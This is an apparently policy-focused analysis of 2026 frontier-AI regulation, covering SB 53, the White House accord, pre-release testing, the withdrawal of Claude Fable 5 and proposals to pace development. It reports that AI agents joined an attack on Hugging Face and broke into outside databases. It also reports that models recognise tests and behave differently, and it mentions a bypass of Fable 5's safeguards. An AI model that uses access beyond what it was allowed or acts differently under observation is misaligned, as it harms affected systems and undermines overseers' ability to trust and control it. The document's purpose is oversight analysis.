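The scope of an investigation can matter more than the redactions in its report. After the Hugging Face attack, the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI's agents had done and reported that about 700 of them had joined the attack. But Mission Local found that OpenAI had limited the inquiry to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore gave useful information about the agents but included almost nothing about the company's management.

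Anthropic compares its METR evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and the bank can't send them away or edit their findings, whereas METR's staff report to METR, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Embedded evaluation has already produced the best outside evidence on how fast AI is accelerating its own development, so legislators should preserve evaluators' access. They should also ensure that evaluators can give the government an unredacted report in confidence and that the company can't exclude its own conduct from the inquiry.

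### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. The main ones are in September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI), which President Trump signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

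- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it gains access to other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the reports

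Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that the companies are to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to hire auditors before they know the standards.

The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei described it to reporters as only "a start", while David Sacks, according to Basu, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The auditors report to the company's board, and for a government that wants information, this is a bigger weakness than the lack of penalties. If the auditors found that a model could escape its controls, the accord wouldn't require anyone to tell CAISI.

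California's SB 53 may unintentionally give the accord a little legal force. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to have effective, independently checked controls when it knew it had none could face a fine, though only of up to $1 million.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to escape the evidence dilemma. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. The study finds that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented, including unauthorised access to outside databases. It still regards the law as a critical first step, but says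 California must obtain enough information about serious incidents, strengthen independent evaluation and prepare for AI that automates its own development.

In its first year, California's SB 53 worked much better at making companies disclose information than at verifying it. Large developers must now publish frameworks, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their models in the summer, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the break-ins triggered the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Outsiders can't count the reports the state has received, because the first public summary isn't due until January 2027.

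Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can test that claim, and Wiener was running for Congress when he made it. But SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, and an auditor might have asked about the irregular activity in May.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, and state officials want to go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to speed up the auditing laws and propose changes. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which include state-written safety standards, mandatory independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting and emergency powers over models. The recommendations need legislation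 to take effect. Moses notes that Californian bills usually take effect the following January, so a law passed in 2027 would normally start in January 2028. An earlier start generally needs a two-thirds vote or another special route.

### Will Washington override the states?

By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 couldn't repeal them, although Moses lists California's among the targets of the order's Justice Department task force. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act barely a week after the order, so the threat did not deter New York.

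Bills in Congress have proposed federal safety rules in exchange for weaker state powers. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have overridden state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and also override state laws.

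The usual argument for an override, that companies can't cope with fifty different laws, is weak for frontier models at present. The three states use the same thresholds and almost the same definitions, and Latham & Watkins expect companies to meet Illinois's requirements with modest adjustments, apart from the audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

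A better argument is that some of the information concerns national security. Arnold and Llerena think states will often lack the expertise and political legitimacy to act on it, and they criticise limits in some state laws on sharing companies' internal risk assessments. A federal reporting law would give the information to the government best able to use it, and Congress could pass one without first abolishing the state laws. SB 53 and SB 315 already let a company comply by meeting a federal standard if the state has recognised it as equivalent. Congress could use this mechanism to spare companies duplicate paperwork while the states kept their laws as a fallback. If Congress overrode the state laws before a federal system was working, state and federal governments would both know less.

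### Can governments use what they receive?

California's Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes, so it needs people who can tell a routine software failure from a sign that a company is losing control of a model. California has begun to hire them, and one of the writers of the Carnegie study now works there. Illinois will charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering its law, and other governments could do the same.

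The national institutes have more expertise but started with very different budgets. Britain gave AISI's predecessor £100 million in 2023, and Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Both figures are too old to show current budgets, but they help explain why AISI became the larger technical organisation. In 2025, AISI advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. Most American civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times what either institute pays.

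The institutes also need compute. When a developer keeps a model's weights secret, a government tester usually runs the model on the company's computers, which saves the government money but lets the company decide how much access to give. For an open-weight model, the tester must supply its own hardware. AISI can use Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 specialised Nvidia chips. Repeatedly testing an AI agent on tasks that take many hours uses far more compute than asking a chatbot questions, so the cost of testing will rise as models improve.

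IFP wants CAISI to have a budget of at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials and companies directly. If CAISI spent half the money on staff at an all-in cost of $400,000 each, it could employ about 105 people and keep $42 million for compute and everything else. That would be enough to test the leading models properly and read incident reports closely. It would not be enough for CAISI to do everything IFP proposes, since seven of IFP's 23 recommendations give CAISI work, from helping to protect model weights to running prize competitions. CAISI's proposed budget is less than 0.3% of the $30 billion or more that OpenAI was seeking in new funding, according to a report cited by Basu.

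Besides funding, CAISI needs to know what information to look for. The most valuable information to collect regularly would be modest: test scores for each company's strongest internal model, the amount of compute it used, and how much of the company's research is now done by AI. If every developer confidentially reported the same measurements each quarter, officials could compare companies and notice a sudden acceleration. SB 53 doesn't require companies to include any of these figures in their summaries.

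The EU's AI Office may soon have useful information, because it can require American developers to answer its questions. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. The United States would need to negotiate such an agreement to learn what its own companies have told European officials.

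## Should governments be able to block the release of a model?

Governments can already do this to some extent. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model worldwide. Congress had passed no law for that purpose. In Europe, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The practical question is therefore how governments should use this power, especially what evidence they should need and how a company can challenge a mistake.

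### What happens in a pre-release test

Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities before customers can use it. Someone must first decide which models to test. Amodei's June proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers know these figures well before release, so they can plan for the test. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can make a model much stronger without more compute. The alternative is to cover any model with certain abilities. This targets danger more directly, but nobody knows whether a model has those abilities until someone tests it, so this approach needs a quick screening test before the full one.

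Testers then need two versions of the model, one with its safeguards reduced or removed and one with the safeguards customers will encounter. Developers frequently give CAISI the first kind, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Removing the safeguards helps testers tell whether a model that refuses to write attack code is unable to write it or has only learned to refuse. Testers also try to get past the safeguards on the customer version. The two versions can deserve different release decisions. For example, Anthropic built Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the same underlying model, but offered only Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, to the general public.

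Different dangers need different tests. For cyberattacks, testers can give a model real software and see how much of an attack it can carry out. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 series, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. Biological tests are less direct. Nobody can responsibly build a weapon to check whether a model's advice works, so testers ask the model questions and set it laboratory problems instead. For loss of control, they put an agent in a situation where it could escape monitoring and watch what it does.

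After a bad result, the developer can improve the safeguards and repeat the test, offer the model only to vetted customers, or withhold it. In the United States, CAISI can recommend but not require any of these steps.

### Why a test cannot prove that an ability is absent

A model that breaks into a test network once has shown that it can, but testers learn much less from a failure. The model may be incapable, or they may have given it poor instructions, weak tools or too little time. It may also have recognised that it was being tested, as models now do more often, and behaved differently.

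Repeating the test can show that a model rarely succeeds at an attack, but not that it never will. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. But at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also covers only the methods that the testers tried. OpenAI acknowledges that no evaluation can cover every product configuration, multi-step attack or real use.

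The main weakness of Amodei's comparison with aircraft is that testers can't be sure they have tried an AI model under harsher conditions than it will meet in use. Engineers can load a wing beyond any force it should meet in flight, but testers don't know what a model's most skilled or patient user will try.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes weeks of testing the model with the US government, AISI and private organisations, which together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. None of them found a method that worked across a wide range of dangerous requests. But within three days of the release, the US government knew of a narrower way around the safeguards.

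The tests were still useful because they would probably have caught a larger weakness. But a law requiring proof of safety would block every frontier model. A workable law has to define how much risk is acceptable and let the government act on evidence that appears after release.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. The agreements cover testing before and after release, including in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. That is a respectable number for a small body, but companies take part voluntarily.

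On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up classified benchmarks for models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a voluntary framework for government access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, would use the benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days.

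The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so the public might wait much longer than a month. The order also rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The access period was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had already invited top AI executives when it abruptly postponed that draft. The order Trump signed was almost the same, apart from the shorter access period and a role for the Commerce Department.

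The order's most serious gap is that its benchmarks cover only cyberattacks. A model that was very good at helping to design biological viruses but mediocre at hacking might never be covered. CAISI can examine other dangers under its own agreements, but the order puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered.

Companies also find it hard to prepare for a secret standard. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public has no chance to comment on it. The framework was due by 1 August. In a letter of 4 August, five Democratic senators asked how the administration judges a model's risk to national security (Sen. Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Two months later the framework was still secret (Gold, *Democrats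 press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government ordering it to stop all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood from officials that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

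Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and said a narrow weakness should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It said applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

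On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that contains the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change", which could cover almost anything.

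Anthropic makes more specific promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it promises to give the government earlier access to the models and their safeguards, along with staff to help with the tests and computing power to run them. Anthropic also added a filter that stops the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but the filter blocks harmless requests more often too, including those from ordinary programmers.

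### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model came under review before the Fable 5 dispute was over. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to initially offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. The US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' source said officials acted because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos.

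OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to a group that *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts at about 20 organisations. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, describes technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives before the White House cleared the wider launch. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

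Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials, whose technical abilities he called "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This is some evidence that the review improved the product, but a company that needs officials' approval for its next model has reason to praise them. OpenAI also said that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

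The GPT-5.6 review was much less disruptive than the Fable 5 directive. Nobody lost a tool they already depended on, and OpenAI knew whom to talk to. But the company had no published standard to meet, and officials had no deadline for giving it an answer. Its promise that the restrictions would be short depended on officials' goodwill.

### Protection, improvisation or political pressure?

The Fable 5 directive responded to a serious danger. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws in April, and Anthropic had argued that the model was too dangerous to release widely. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the government had simply believed Anthropic's warnings. According to Sobhan, the administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse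 such models.

However, an export control was badly suited to that danger. Anyone who knew how to bypass the safeguards could do so, whatever their nationality, and the directive as written did not stop American criminals. It also barred British officials at AISI, who had helped to test Fable 5. Anthropic later found that weaker models already on the market, including a Chinese one, could do what the bypass had unlocked in Fable 5. The company was defending itself, so its findings need some caution. But if they are right, blocking Fable 5 kept very little from attackers.

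Anthropic's bad relations with the administration make political pressure plausible. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Bove cites a report in *Politico* that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. OpenAI, which had been cooperating with the administration before the directive, received a request instead of an order.

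Still, the government restricted OpenAI's model too, two weeks later and over similar abilities. A request was enough because OpenAI had not yet released the model. If the aim was to punish Anthropic, the government gave up quickly and on fairly mild terms. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that the politics behind the reversal remain unclear, including the role of an alleged link to China.

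Improvisation explains more of what happened. Fable 5 came out only a week after the executive order, when agencies still had most of their 60 days left to design a process. Officials who learned of a weakness therefore used a power they already had, although it was the wrong one. Improvisation also explains why the letter had so little detail and why the two companies' cases went so differently. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who calls the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

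That reading is kinder to the officials than the political one, but it isn't very reassuring. Without published criteria, a government can't show that it treated a company fairly even when it did. Roytburg and Nolan also report critics' warnings that an informal system with no appeal lets officials choose who gets access to the market. A company that opposes the government on some other matter may reasonably wonder whether officials will hold that against its next release.

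### How bad must a result be?

Part of the problem in June was that governments and companies had no common way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four points:

1. how far it takes the user beyond what other tools can already do
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with
3. how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
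4. how easily other people can find it

The first point matters most for a decision to block, because a model that can do something alarming adds little danger if criminals can already do it with a free model. Companies shouldn't decide the final scores, because each has an interest in calling its own weaknesses minor. A government body could adopt the scale, test the bypass itself and publish the score at which it would act.

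A severity score also helps officials choose a proportionate response. They might ask for a fix within days if the score is moderate, limit the model to vetted users if it is high, and reserve complete withdrawal for a bypass that gives many people a dangerous new ability. In June the government went straight to the most disruptive response.

### Proposals for binding tests

Testing has to be compulsory to affect a reluctant company. The main American proposals would all require some kind of test or assessment, but they differ widely on what happens after a bad result.

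| Proposal | Who tests | Which models | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June plan | CAISI | The most capable | CAISI recommends changes |
| Warner's July bill | Federal government, with the NSA giving guidance | Those with certain abilities | The company decides what to do |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Advanced or high-risk | No deployment without compliance |
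| Amodei's June framework | Independent evaluators | Above thresholds for compute and company size | Government can block or deter release |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | Frontier models | Commerce Department must persuade a court |
| Microsoft's December plan | Government | Frontier models | Separate emergency powers |

Warner's July bill, the Secure AI Development Act, is close to a compulsory version of the executive order. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that developers would have to give the government access, but wouldn't need its approval or have to fix what it found. The NSA director would share guidance that the company could choose to act on. The government couldn't stop the release of a dangerous model, but it would know about the model before the public did and could warn hospitals or power companies.

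The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further. According to CircleID's *US Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems*, developers of high-risk models would have to submit safety data to a federal evaluation programme and could not deploy a model without complying. On this description, the ban mainly penalises developers who refuse to take part. A law meant to stop dangerous models also needs to define which results count as a failure. Otherwise, a company could comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

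The Department of Energy is a reasonable choice for some of this work, since it runs the national nuclear laboratories and is used to handling secrets. But it would need to recruit AI specialists whom CAISI already struggles to afford, and one good federal testing body would be better than two competing for the same few people.

Amodei's framework gives governments the clearest power to block a release. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The threshold based on research spending is a good idea because it would cover a company that builds a powerful model but sells almost nothing. Amodei accepts that governments could begin with a lighter approach and strengthen it as evaluators gain experience. Anthropic's leaked draft was much weaker. The requirement to persuade a court shows how hard it is to act quickly while protecting against abuse,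 because a judge might need weeks to understand the evidence, and the model could be widely available by then.

A better arrangement might let the government block a release immediately for a short period, perhaps 14 days, and require a court's approval for anything longer. The government would give the company its evidence and reasons on the first day, sharing secret details with staff who have security clearance. Anthropic would have had a much better chance of correcting a mistake in June under such a rule. Congress should also make this process the normal way to stop a domestic release, because if officials can still use export controls instead, they may choose whichever power has fewer conditions.

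Private testers could do much of the testing. They can pay higher salaries than a ministry and specialise in one danger. But if a developer chooses and pays its tester, the tester has a reason to be lenient. California's SB 813 addresses part of this problem by having the state approve testers, but the scheme is voluntary. A compulsory scheme could license the testers, let the government assign them to companies, and have CAISI repeat a sample of their tests. CAISI would also have to do any work that needs classified information.

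### Which bill did the Senate block?

Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected on 29 September 2026 and stopped the bill, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

Two other bills from the same month are easy to confuse with this one. About two weeks earlier, the Senate had blocked an attempt by John Kennedy, a Republican, to advance his AI Emergency Button Act in the same way, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Hawley and Blumenthal, meanwhile, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol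 Hill* (2026).

An objection of this kind is little evidence of how many senators support a bill, and Warner could still seek an ordinary vote. But the wider outlook was poor. On the same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that the leaders of the AI companies were at the White House that day to sign its voluntary accord, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

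### Delay

By METR's latest estimate, the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which means it grows by about a fifth in 30 days and about three quarters in 90. A company that waited 90 days to release a model while its rivals did not would lose a lot of business.

If every leading company has to wait, the order in which they release models stays roughly the same, and each can keep using its model for its own research. The delay then mostly harms customers, including the people who defend computer systems, as OpenAI complained in June. Giving defenders early access reduces that harm, and testers could shorten the wait after training by starting with unfinished versions of a model.

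OpenAI's plan lets a company release its model if CAISI misses the deadline. This protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but a government could defeat the system by not hiring enough testers. Allowing one extension, with published reasons, would be safer. Warner's July bill doesn't require approval, so it avoids an open-ended wait. Amodei's framework and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would need strict deadlines, since either could otherwise keep a model off the market indefinitely.

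### Favouritism

The companies that received GPT-5.6 early had almost two weeks with a model that their competitors couldn't use. Ropes & Gray warn that the executive order may in effect create a tiered system, in which certain companies get the most capable models before others. Participation is also less voluntary for developers than the order suggests. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who decline to take part might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners themselves.

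Choosing early-access partners by what they do would help. The order already lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get access to cybersecurity tools. A published rule could give early access to organisations like these and to makers of widely used software, and require them to use the model only for defence. Good contacts in Washington would then not be enough to get a consulting firm or an investment bank an early copy.

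Independent evaluators, as in Amodei's framework, would make it harder for officials to invent a reason to block an unpopular company's model. The final decision would still be political unless the law set out the criteria. An agency head who answers to the president would find it hard to resist White House pressure, so published reasons and a quick appeal matter in any system with a power to block.

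### Leaks and secret standards

Giving outsiders an unreleased model creates another opportunity to steal it. The executive order promises protection for confidential information and intellectual property, but Ropes & Gray note that the details were still open. The safest method is usually to run the tests on the developer's own computers, with government staff controlling them and recording the results, so that the weights never leave the company. Classified tests are harder to arrange this way, because the government doesn't want the company to see the questions.

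The NSA also collects intelligence from foreign computer systems, so it has its own use for a model that finds unknown flaws. Its officials might be tempted to keep such a flaw for spying instead of telling the software's maker. Ropes & Gray point out that foreign developers may also be unwilling to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. CAISI would be more acceptable as the main tester, with the NSA supplying secret test material when necessary.

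Some secrecy is justified, since a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass. But the government could still announce which abilities it tests and roughly what level it considers dangerous, much as schools publish a syllabus without publishing the exam.

### Models that never reach the test

A requirement to test models before release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered it before the break-in. A law could instead require a test when a company first gives a model broad internal access, though limiting internal use would be a larger step than requiring a test.

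A government cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied its weights, so testing before publication is its last real chance to act. It therefore makes sense to test open-weight models more strictly than closed ones, and always without safeguards, since users can remove them.

An American law could require such tests of American companies but not of Chinese ones, whose free models are only some months behind. The United States could stop American cloud companies from offering an untested foreign model, but it couldn't stop a criminal from downloading it. Amodei's thresholds might formally apply to Chinese developers, but fines would do little to deter a company with no American business.

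For cyberattacks, then, blocking an American model mostly delays the threat until a freely available model can do the same things, and the delay helps only if people use it to repair software. The executive order provides for a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies look for flaws, check them and decide which to fix first. Every decision to hold back a model because of its hacking ability should come with a list of the repairs the government wants finished before that model, or an open-weight equivalent, is released.

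## Can AI development be slowed, and would other countries follow?

Testing a model before release does little to limit how fast its developer builds the next one. On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit that speed. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest AI companies use for research and make them wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Whether such a law would make people safer depends a good deal on what companies elsewhere do, especially in China.

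### Pacing, pausing and banning

Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it. Its best-known supporter is Dario Amodei, who rejects a pause partly because he worries about authoritarian states. He also considers a pause infeasible, sees great benefits in AI, and thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. According to Parekh, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's September call for pacing.

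A pause stops the training of more capable models for a fixed time, or until developers meet some condition. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months, but the companies did not stop. In mid-2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause development, loosely modelled on the agreements that limited intermediate-range missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University quoted in Scientific American, did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic has since delayed its next model by six weeks, which is some evidence against his view, though the delay is far short of a global pause.

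The most far-reaching proposal is a ban on superintelligence, as called for in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. Supporters of a ban think that nobody knows how to control such a system and that a mistake could be permanent.

People use these words loosely. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says the legislators' package would establish a "temporary moratorium" on self-improving AI, but the main provisions of SB 27 would limit the use of AI in AI research without stopping it. Some people support a mild measure in the hope that a stronger one will follow. In *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues back the bill partly because it might allow time to arrange a longer slowdown. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors.

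### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit known for warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Their draft has four main rules:

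- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
- Researchers must stop work that would advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.
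- Countries that refuse to join face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition may escalate to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project.

People could go on using existing models, but the limit on training new ones is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised the industry in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could legally train another like it.

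The ban on research is the hardest part to accept, and Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They include the ban because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. After four years, a developer could do with roughly 10²² operations what had taken 10²⁴ at the start. Without the ban, the compute limit would have to keep falling, and regulators would eventually need to monitor home computers, which they oppose.

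The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want to rely on that being enough. They also list the drawbacks: lost benefits, some risk of authoritarian abuse, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and the loss of America's lead. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Those first steps make sense even to someone who thinks the full agreement goes much too far.

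### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November plan is far milder and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what he wants in a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block training and internal use as well as release.
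3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access that employees have.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

The last two are pacing in the strict sense. Parekh explains the fifth as a set of capability thresholds, under which a company could not train or deploy a stronger model unless its safety and security had improved to match. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states may exceed. That differs from the bill his company had been circulating in October.

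### Thresholds, caps, waits and transfers

A threshold is a level of ability or automation, set in advance, at which a new rule applies. Anthropic's safety policy has one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which is met if the company observes or expects the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met because it expected the acceleration, and twenty days later it announced its 14-day waiting period. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

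Anthropic wrote that threshold, collected most of the evidence and decided for itself when it had crossed the line. METR found that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. A legal threshold would need a figure that outsiders can check. One candidate is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, according to the Anthropic data that Chan and colleagues cite. The volume of code would be a poor choice because it is easy to inflate. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that Anthropic's typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as two years earlier, but nobody thinks its models improved eight times as fast.

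A cap on research compute limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making better models. SB 27's cap would apply from 1 April 2027 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The bill does not yet specify the percentage. If it were 40%, a company using 60,000 of its 100,000 chips for research would have to move 20,000 to other work, such as serving customers. Alternatively, it could keep all 60,000 on research by buying another 50,000 chips to serve customers. The cap would therefore constrain a fast-growing company much less than a stagnant one.

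A waiting period keeps a new model out of the research that produces its successor. Under SB 27, the company could still train, evaluate and sell the model during that period, and use it for safety and security work. The period restarts each time the company changes the model's weights. Otherwise, a company could avoid the wait by improving one approved model in many small steps.

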